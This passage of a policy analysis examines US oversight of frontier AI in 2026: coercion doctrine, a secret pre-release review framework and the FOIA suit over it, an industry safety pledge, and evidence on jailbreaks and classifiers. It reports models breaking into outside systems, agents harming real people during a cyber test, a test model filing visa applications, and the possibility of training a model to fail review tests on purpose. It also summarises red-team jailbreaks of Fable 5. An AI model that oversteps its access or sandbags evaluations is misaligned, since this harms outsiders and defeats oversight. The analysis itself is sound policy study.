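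No developer is publicly known to have declined the review without consequences, which would be the clearest proof that it is voluntary. The nearest thing to an early release is Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the president signed the order and well before there was a framework to join. By Sacks's account, Anthropic then refused to repair or withdraw Fable 5, and the export order followed. If he is right, the only known refusal of an informal request led to the company losing its two newest models within days. But that request concerned a model already on sale, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen to a developer that declined a review before release. Other refusals may have gone unnoticed, because the designation process is classified and neither side has to announce a refusal.

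### How US courts separate persuasion from coercion

In free speech cases, American courts have developed a test for informal government pressure. Officials may criticise, advise and try to persuade, but they may not use threats to make a private company suppress speech that the government could not lawfully ban itself.

The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that looked for books and magazines unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it wrote to distributors on official paper, listed the titles it objected to and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. It also reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions to the state's attorney general, and that the local police had the list. A police officer usually visited later to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped taking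 orders for the listed books and returned unsold copies. The state argued that the commission had only given advice, which anyone could ignore. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officers.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association sued Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's frontier AI office. After a school shooting in 2018, Vullo urged insurers and banks to reconsider their links with gun groups. The NRA alleged that she also privately offered to go easy on unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with such groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. An official's conduct is coercive if a reasonable listener would take it, in context, as a threat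 of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's wording and tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. In 2025 an appeals court nevertheless dismissed the claim against Vullo personally, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

The text of Executive Order 14409 does well on this test. Its wording is mild, it mentions no consequences for not taking part, and it gives the NSA no power over releases. A reasonable developer could have read it on 2 June as an invitation rather than a requirement.

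Ten days later, the Commerce Department, one of the agencies the order names for consultation, showed that it could shut down a model. Kessler's remark to Congress about tools is the evidence most damaging to the government, because it came from an official with power over the companies and linked a refusal to a penalty. His statement is less specific than the offer Vullo allegedly made to Lloyd's, and he was answering a legislator's question, not writing to a developer. Still, any company that exports a frontier model would be unwise to ignore it.

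A developer could have trouble winning a lawsuit on this basis. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and lawyers disagree about whether releasing a model is speech. The claim is stronger for source code than for weights, because people read and write source code. The government would also say that it was trying to prevent cyberattacks, not suppress opinions. A customer would also have to prove causation. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court held that social media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts could not sue, because they had not shown that the platforms would have acted differently without it. A business that had to wait for GPT-5.6 would need to prove that OpenAI delayed the model because of a threat, but OpenAI has said publicly that it agreed to a request.

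### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. The White House responded on 29 September with a pledge, which news reports call either the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities or the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fills about a page and calls for four layers of control:

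1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
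4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the document, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the pact only "a start".

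A company can apparently refuse this pledge without penalty. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, and the document sets no penalty for staying out. Breaking the pledge carries no penalty either, so it is only "morally binding". The reports in the four layers go to the company's own board, so a signatory could find serious faults in its controls and keep them from both the government and the public. BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for several industries, argues in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* that independent parties need to be able to assess whether companies keep their commitments. The promised auditors could do this if they published their findings.

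Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable. He sees the pledge as a path towards an industry standard and in many ways a positive step, though he thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Since the signing, the White House has made the pledge more definite by setting deadlines for the companies to hire auditors and adopt minimum standards. The government now sets the timetable for what began as the companies' own promise, but it has not said what it will do if a company misses a deadline.

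### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump created a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names the other members as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

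The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the members commissioned a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology will write it. Sacks co-chairs that council, so he will help to advise on a policy he has already taken a side on by defending the June order in public.

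The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, but the leaders had already warned AI companies in writing. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes their warning that they would not accept late reports or weak repairs, and that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early notice of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the September pledge. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

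No federal statute requires developers to send the task force such notices. Yet the warning is closer to the Rhode Island commission's letters than anything in Executive Order 14409 is. The task force has no evident power to punish a company, but its members run agencies that do, and they promised not to tolerate a particular kind of conduct but did not say what they would do about it. A developer that ignored them would be taking a considerable risk. Judged by what happens to a company that refuses, incident reporting is becoming a requirement, even though the duty is sensible and many developers already report incidents. The constitutional claim would again be difficult, because the officials are asking companies to give them information, not to suppress anything.

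### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

After the September meeting, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse of AI. He did not mention the FTC, which already had an inquiry under way. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as part of an inquiry that began in the summer. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

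A company cannot simply decline these demands, because the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce them. They rest on a statute that forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. For now they require companies to hand over information but not to change their safeguards. That could change if the inquiry ends in settlements. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to changes in how it designs its models. In past data security settlements with the FTC, companies agreed to maintain a security programme and submit to outside assessments, often for 20 years. A similar settlement here would be a safety requirement with a legal basis, and the FTC normally publishes proposed settlements for public comment before making them final.

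The same statute could give the September pledge some legal force. The FTC has long treated broken public promises, such as those in privacy policies, as deceptive practices. If a signatory told its customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when no auditor had, the commission could bring a case. Punishing a company for poor controls would be harder because the pledge sets no measurable standard for them.

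Ferguson helps lead the task force, which wants developers to report their failures early, and he also chairs the agency that is investigating two of those developers over their failures. Unless the government says how it will use the reports, lawyers may well advise companies to report as little as possible.

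## Secret rules and what a government must publish

The federal review of frontier models, in which companies give the government unreleased models, has had written terms since the end of July 2026. The terms are seven pages long, and the White House has shown them only to companies it invited.

Secret law means rules that a government applies but does not publish. In 2002 John Gilmore tried to take a domestic flight without showing identification. Airline staff told him that the government required identification, but nobody would show him the rule. He sued, and in *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006) a federal appeals court read the rule in private and upheld it. The judges thought Gilmore had fair notice, because the staff had told him what he had to do. But he could not check whether the staff had described the rule correctly or argue that its wording went too far.

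Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, made the classic argument against secret rules in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king called Rex who fails in eight ways to give his country a legal system. In one attempt, Rex writes a code and promises to decide every case by it, but keeps the text a state secret. Fuller's most obvious objection is that people cannot follow a rule they cannot read. He knew that most citizens never read statutes, but thought publication worthwhile even if only one in a hundred did, because others copy the people who know the rules. He also argued that the public can only criticise a rule it has seen, and that without a published text nobody can catch officials who disregard it.

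The White House could reply that its framework is voluntary and therefore not law. For developers, the strength of that reply depends on whether they could safely decline the review, which is doubtful. It fails for a security firm that wanted early access to a model and did not get it, because that firm never agreed to anything. Fuller's point about obedience is weakest for the companies that officials briefed, since they know roughly what the government wants, but his point about catching officials applies to everyone.

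American law already requires much of what Fuller argued for. Under the Freedom of Information Act, federal agencies must publish their general rules and policies without waiting for a request. An agency may not penalise a person under a rule it should have published unless that person actually knew of it. Anyone can ask for other records, and the agency may refuse only under one of nine exemptions.

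### Seven unpublished pages

President Trump's June order did not classify the framework, which was due by 1 August, or require anyone to publish it. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official added that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

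The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies and told them it would stay private. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that they also planned to hold a public event later in the month to promote it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts or something else. The framework was still secret on 6 October, when Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported new questions from the opposition.

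Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the August meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered frontier model has state-of-the-art capabilities, poses national security risks, and is closed, meaning the developer does not release it for others to download. The framework does not clearly define either "state of the art" or a national security risk. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office runs the review. Officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The tests should therefore reflect what customers will get, but a developer would learn of a serious problem late.

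The vague definition causes the most trouble for a developer just behind the leaders. Suppose its new model can do what the best models could do six months ago. The developer can't tell from the phrase "state of the art" whether to plan for a 30-day wait. The order lets it ask the government, but it can't see the test and hasn't read the terms. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, but those companies can't rely on that unless they are told.

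Leaving out open models, whose weights anyone can download, is a larger policy choice. The framework reportedly has a clause stating that nothing in it restricts an open model after its release. Outside researchers depend on open models, and American developers of them compete with Chinese developers. But nobody can recall or repair weights that thousands of people have copied, so a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The public can raise this serious objection only because somebody leaked the clause.

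### The letter from left and right

In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. Other signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. Gold (2026) noted in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations.

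The signatories argued that public oversight is needed when a process gives officials first access to a powerful technology and perhaps the means to withhold it from the public. They feared that a text known only to the largest companies would entrench those companies' models. They pointed out that Congress was trying to write its own rules without having seen the administration's. They accepted that there might be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions", but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

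The signatories had no evidence that the framework favours large companies, and could hardly have had any without seeing the text. The worry that secrecy will keep firms out of the review is more practical and better supported. According to Semafor, people in the industry expected some firms that had missed the briefing to stay out because they knew too little about the review. If they were right, secrecy reduces the number of models the government gets to test. In an August letter about access to AI models (U.S. Senate, 2026), senators warned that customers who fear losing an American model through a "black-box" government process may choose a Chinese one.

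### The request, the lawsuit and the refusal

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the records from ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which the government and companies coordinate the repair of newly found software flaws. The White House had announced GOLD EAGLE in July without naming any participants.

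The group asked for a quick answer. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", and two of the other agencies did not reply in time. In March, ONCD had proposed its first rules for handling such requests. *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026) includes a commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure of records to the public".

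Protect Democracy sued in federal court in Washington on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) applies the secret-law argument to each body that might hold officials to account. It argues that Congress cannot properly oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review an action they cannot identify. It adds that a company that officials exclude cannot find out why, so the public cannot rule out favouritism. The complaint does not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. The group's case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), calls for rigorous tests of frontier models.

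The complaint also contrasts the government's secrecy with how much was published after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on what went wrong, and two independent research groups had published their own analysis. The lawyers pointed out that the people trying to prevent a repeat could not know whether the government tests for that kind of failure in its review.

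Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed with the complaint, asks for an early court order making the agencies answer by 30 September. The lawyers argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so records delivered on the usual timetable would describe decisions long past. They cited earlier cases in which judges ordered agencies to hurry, including one about the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping.

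In mid-September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government nevertheless declined to produce the documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. ONCD answered for all four agencies and withheld everything it had found, 30 records with 60 pages in total. It supplied a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record so that a court can judge the refusal. The news site Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out its contents:

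| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of the executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming approved trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The earliest message in the index naming trusted partners is five weeks older than the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. The only record ONCD listed on legal authority is a draft from nine days before Trump signed the order. The search found no later record of which statute supports the framework or GOLD EAGLE. ONCD also listed no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

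### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national defence or foreign policy. ONCD wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Two months earlier, Protect Democracy had argued that the executive order classified only the benchmarking method. It said the framework appeared to be unclassified because an official had suggested this and the government had shared the framework with private companies.

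Several explanations could reconcile the official's remark with ONCD's letter. The official may have spoken loosely. The framework may repeat part of the classified threshold, in which case that passage is classified but the rest need not be. ONCD may also have classified the document after the request arrived. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, allows this if a senior official takes charge of the decision, but forbids classifying a document to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. ONCD's wording doesn't match the order's standards well, which are "serious damage" for secret information and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. If the text was already classified on 4 August, officials could lawfully show it only to company staff with security clearances.

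Courts usually defer to the government on national security, and they do not treat an unnamed official's comment to a reporter as a formal disclosure. Exemption 1 is therefore the government's best chance of keeping the framework secret, provided that someone with the authority to classify the framework has done so.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. ONCD cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies tell the government about attacks and defences against them without their reports becoming public. The act protects a bank's report of the address of a server attacking it, for example, but a framework that officials wrote is hard to describe as a company's report about a threat. Protect Democracy had already described the act in its complaint as protecting the information that participants share.

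Exemption 4 covers confidential business information that the government has obtained from somebody else. ONCD claimed it for the messages about trusted partners because the names came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. The claim is strong for the names, because the Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that information counts as confidential if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government on a promise of privacy. The claim is weaker for the government's own decisions about which customers to approve, which anyone looking for favouritism would need to see. A judge could order ONCD to black out the names and release the rest.

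Exemption 5 protects internal documents that the government could withhold in an ordinary lawsuit, such as drafts, legal advice and communications with the president. It fits the draft executive order much better than the framework, which Protect Democracy stressed in its memorandum "exists in final form". In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to let agencies use this exemption to hide the working law they apply.

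The privilege for presidential communications is broader, because it can cover finished documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ruled that it did not protect an unclassified directive on development aid that the Obama administration had circulated widely among agencies. The judge also criticised the idea of governing by "secret law". That ruling helps the plaintiff, because Trump's officials went further and showed the AI framework to private companies.

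Even where an exemption applies, an agency must release the parts it can reasonably separate. In a different case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado quoted the usual test, which lets an agency withhold non-exempt material only if it is "inextricably intertwined" with exempt material. ONCD wrote that it could not separate anything in any of the 60 pages. This is its hardest claim to believe because, if the reporting is right, one of those pages has a clause under which open models are left alone, and it is difficult to see how a spy would use that.

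Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. The judge may read the pages in private before deciding, as the appeals court did in Gilmore's case.

### The best reasons for secrecy

The best reasons for secrecy concern the test itself. Some of its tasks may rely on real software flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing the tasks would then show criminals which flaws to exploit. Publication could also show foreign intelligence services which techniques the NSA knows about and which it has missed.

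Publishing a test can also ruin it because the questions can end up in the internet text that developers use to train models. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about a thousand new arithmetic problems to match those in a well-known public test. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, though the leading models showed little sign of this. In the government's test, however, a developer may want a low score, because a high one brings a review. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail exactly the published tasks while leaving it just as dangerous.

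Companies also share more information when the government keeps it confidential. In the 1980s the nuclear industry's institute gave its reports on plant incidents to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission keep them private. An advocacy group asked for the reports, and in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) a federal appeals court let the commission refuse because the judges did not want to cut off information that companies provided voluntarily. An AI developer that expects its unreleased model's weaknesses to be made public has the same reason to withhold information, and a voluntary review depends entirely on developers' cooperation.

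Bank regulation has been through a similar argument. *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites banking as a field in which outside auditors know how regulators define a violation. That is broadly true, but the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, which estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession, was long a partial exception. The Fed published the hypothetical recession but withheld details of its calculations, partly to stop banks from arranging their investments to suit its models. Banking groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on them, even though it had a good argument that disclosure would help banks game the test.

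### Which parts the arguments reach

The arguments for keeping the test items secret are convincing, and neither the coalition nor Protect Democracy has asked to see the items. The government can still publish test results without revealing the questions. CAISI did this until officials told it to pause its public reports while the June order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

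It is less clear whether the threshold should be secret. A foreign government could learn from it what American officials consider dangerous, and Axios reads the order as classifying both the threshold and the test. But a developer cannot aim just below a passing score on a test it has never seen, so publishing the threshold reveals much less if the tasks stay secret. Officials could describe the threshold in words, such as "able to break into a defended company network without human help." A developer could judge roughly where it stood from that description, which would not help an attacker.

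The remaining criteria decide which kinds of model are covered and, presumably, what officials do with the results. There is almost no security reason to keep these criteria secret. A phrase like "state of the art" is too general to help anyone attack a network or cheat on a test. Publishing it would show how vague it is, which might embarrass the officials who wrote it.

Companies' need for confidence is a reason to publish the procedures. A company will hand over its most valuable product more readily if it can read how long the government may keep it, who may use it and what happens if somebody leaks it. Its investors and insurers will also want to know. Officials would have good reason to withhold the location of the secure facilities and how the logs work, but those details could go in an unpublished annex.

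The names of participating developers are rarely secret. OpenAI announced its own participation, and in July Google said it had given the government a model before release, as Forlini reported. A smaller company, however, may not want competitors to know it has a powerful model on the way. The government could address that concern by naming each developer only after its model is on sale.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the names of trusted partners. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would help a thief pick the one with the weakest security, and it would show a developer's competitors who its customers are. Officials could avoid both problems and still publish how they choose partners, how many they have approved in each sector and whether foreign governments are eligible. Foreign governments' eligibility was unclear in August, according to Axios' *White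 House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Publishing the names also becomes less risky with time. GPT-5.6 went on general release in July, so a list of the organisations that had it in June would no longer help a thief find anything scarce.

None of the arguments for secrecy justifies withholding the legal basis for a requirement. Citing a statute would not help a hacker or reveal anything about a company. Attorney-client privilege protects government lawyers' advice, but officials can name the law they rely on without disclosing that advice. If they believe that a voluntary programme needs no statute, they could say so.

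### How nuclear regulators divide the material

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its security rules but withholds the details. Its regulations describe in general terms the attack that guards at a nuclear power plant must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. The attackers are well trained and willing to die, and they may have explosives, a vehicle bomb and help from an employee. The number of attackers and the size of the bomb appear only in restricted guidance. In 1980 Congress created a category for such material, "safeguards information", which the commission must protect even though it is unclassified. Congress has passed no such law for tests of AI models, which helps explain why ONCD had to rely on several general exemptions.

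The commission also began with private orders in an emergency. In 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered plant operators to prepare for a more severe threat. Two years later Congress told it to write a public rule. The commission published a proposal, took comments and issued the final version in 2007. Many people had asked it to make plants defend themselves against hijacked airliners. It declined, saying this was mainly a job for the military and the aviation authorities. Public Citizen, which also signed the 2026 letter on AI, sued and lost in 2009. It still got a reasoned answer from the commission and a court's judgment on that answer, without learning how many attackers the guards must be ready for.

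Someone outside the commission still needed to review the protected details. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined how the commission had decided on them. It found that the commission had changed some of its staff's proposals after hearing from the nuclear industry. The auditors warned that this made it look as though the changes were based on what the industry considered feasible rather than on an assessment of the terrorist threat. They published this conclusion without revealing the details.

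Frontier models change faster than reactors, so a rule that took four years to write would be out of date by the time it took effect. American agencies can move faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication and which they can revise after reading the comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security often uses this method for export controls on advanced chips.

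## Evidence that a safeguard is needed and that it works

An agency that issues an interim rule can put off the public comments, but it still has to explain what evidence it relied on. To justify a safeguard for a frontier model, the evidence has to support three claims:

1. The model can do something dangerous.
2. The developer's present safeguards fail to prevent it.
3. The required safeguard would help, at a bearable cost.

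Each claim can be true while the others are false. A model that can write ransomware does not need a new filter if its existing one works. An unreliable filter does little harm if the model only provides information that is already in textbooks. Even if a model is dangerous and its existing safeguards are inadequate, a new requirement is pointless if criminals can easily get around it.

Whether a safeguard is needed also depends on what people could do without the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned the report after he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

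### Testing what a model can do

Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability usually comes from capability tests, which evaluators often run with the model's safeguards switched off. CAISI's agreements with developers cover such tests before and after release. NIST said when it announced the May 2026 agreements that they also allow work in classified facilities and that specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Officials can therefore learn what a model can do before its release, as long as the developer cooperates.

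A high score is strong evidence that the model can do the task, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because a more skilled tester might have got more out of it. Bommasani and colleagues called the methods of 2025 "nascent and ad hoc" and cited evidence that models can often detect a test. High scores also need careful interpretation. In a study that Bommasani and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

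Testers can make the task more realistic, at some risk. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), British testers gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs the agents acted against real people outside the test. The institute paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

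Trials with people test more directly whether a model helps somebody do harm, which is what policymakers want to know. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial in which 50 biologists and 50 students worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The group with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Such trials take months to organise, so the developer has often replaced the model by the time the results are available.

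Incident records show what has gone wrong in real use. They can settle whether a danger exists, but only after somebody has been harmed, and a clean record proves little. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986.

### Attacking the safeguards

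Evidence that safeguards fail comes mainly from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes red-teaming by US and UK government bodies. Anthropic gave the testers several versions of its models, ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and the scores that its filters assigned to each request. The testers found universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous requests. One of these led Anthropic to redesign the safeguard rather than patch the individual vulnerability.

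The testers had so much inside knowledge that they probably found weaknesses much faster than an outsider would have. Their success shows what a well-informed attacker could do, which is useful for fixing a filter but is weaker evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do. Failed attacks are also hard to interpret, because the next attacker may try something new.

One way to make the results comparable is to measure what a successful attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports this for four models tested under identical conditions. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI published the results on 29 July, four weeks after Anthropic had brought Fable 5 back with a new filter, so they can't show how strong Fable 5's original safeguards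 were. But they do raise a question about the government's consistency, because the only developer whose models it had ordered restricted was one of the two whose safeguards held.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The evidence behind the June order also came from red-teaming. Amazon's researchers used prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. This account comes from Anthropic. Amazon told reporters that it does not share the details of its discussions with governments.

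Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, gave a second account after reading the report. She said the researchers had found the vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the research, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Her opinion carries weight because few outsiders have seen the report, although she got it from Anthropic.

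Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but others could check it because the models were already available. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the capabilities in the Amazon report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. A group of leading cybersecurity experts also argued that less powerful models had the same problem, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

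If this is right, the Amazon report shows very little marginal risk, but officials may still have had reason to worry. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. The official was thinking of the abilities that the filter restricts, whereas Anthropic had tested what got past the filter. No one disputes that those abilities are exceptional. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

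*AISN #75*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, bases the government's case on Anthropic's own decision that the model was too dangerous for general release without its safeguards. If people could easily bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version posed much the same danger, and a government might well intervene over a similar danger in any other technology.

The case for the order therefore depends on whether a narrow bypass is a sign that a wide one will follow. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon report convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing the model's more dangerous abilities were about to appear. Fortune (2026) relays a Politico report that Dario Amodei argued against this view in several calls with senior officials, saying the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak.

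Anthropic later explained that its filters, which it calls classifiers, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. For example, they refuse to help a user find flaws in a program, even though the user may own it. This creates a "safety margin" around the dangerous requests, such as one for a working chain of exploits. Anthropic says the Amazon technique only got requests within this margin past the filters. It also reported on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. That is reassuring, but the public had been able to attack the model for only about four days.

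Officials may have had other evidence. Axios reported that at least five other companies had also called the administration, but did not report what they said. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The Amazon finding may therefore have been the trigger for the order more than the reason for it. If so, the public has not seen the evidence that mattered most to officials. The public evidence for the model's underlying ability is strong, but the evidence that its safeguards failed is much weaker.

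### The new classifier and CAISI's verdict

On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. In the talks that followed, according to Herrera and Nolan, the officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, although many security experts think no known technique can achieve that. Anthropic trained a better classifier instead.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 would get through at a 99% block rate and 10 at 99.9%. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it had tested or how much they varied. The figure also applies only to a technique that Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

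When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may get much the same answer as before. If the technique was harmless, as Anthropic maintains, this is not a fault, but the new filter did little for security. The filter did more for security if officials were right to fear that people would build on the technique to reach abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

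Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". In the government's own public comment, Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he gave no test results.

The department's decision to impose the order is odd if CAISI thought the old safeguards were so strong, since Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the analysis was CAISI's job. But CAISI may have reached its view of the old safeguards only during the talks, or its earlier analysis may have concerned what the model could do without them. A short public statement from CAISI, with dates, would settle the matter.

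### Why a high catch rate is not enough

Anthropic warned that the new filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked much of their ordinary defensive work, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic has not said how many more false alarms the new filter causes, so showing why they matter requires hypothetical numbers.

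Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. A filter stops 99% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of the other requests.

- It stops 99 attacks and misses one.
- It blocks 2% of 9,999,900 harmless requests, which is 199,998.
- Of the 200,097 requests it blocks in total, about one in 2,000 is an attack.

Attacks are so rare that a filter with even a small error rate on harmless requests blocks far more harmless requests than attacks. For half of the blocked requests to be attacks, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000.

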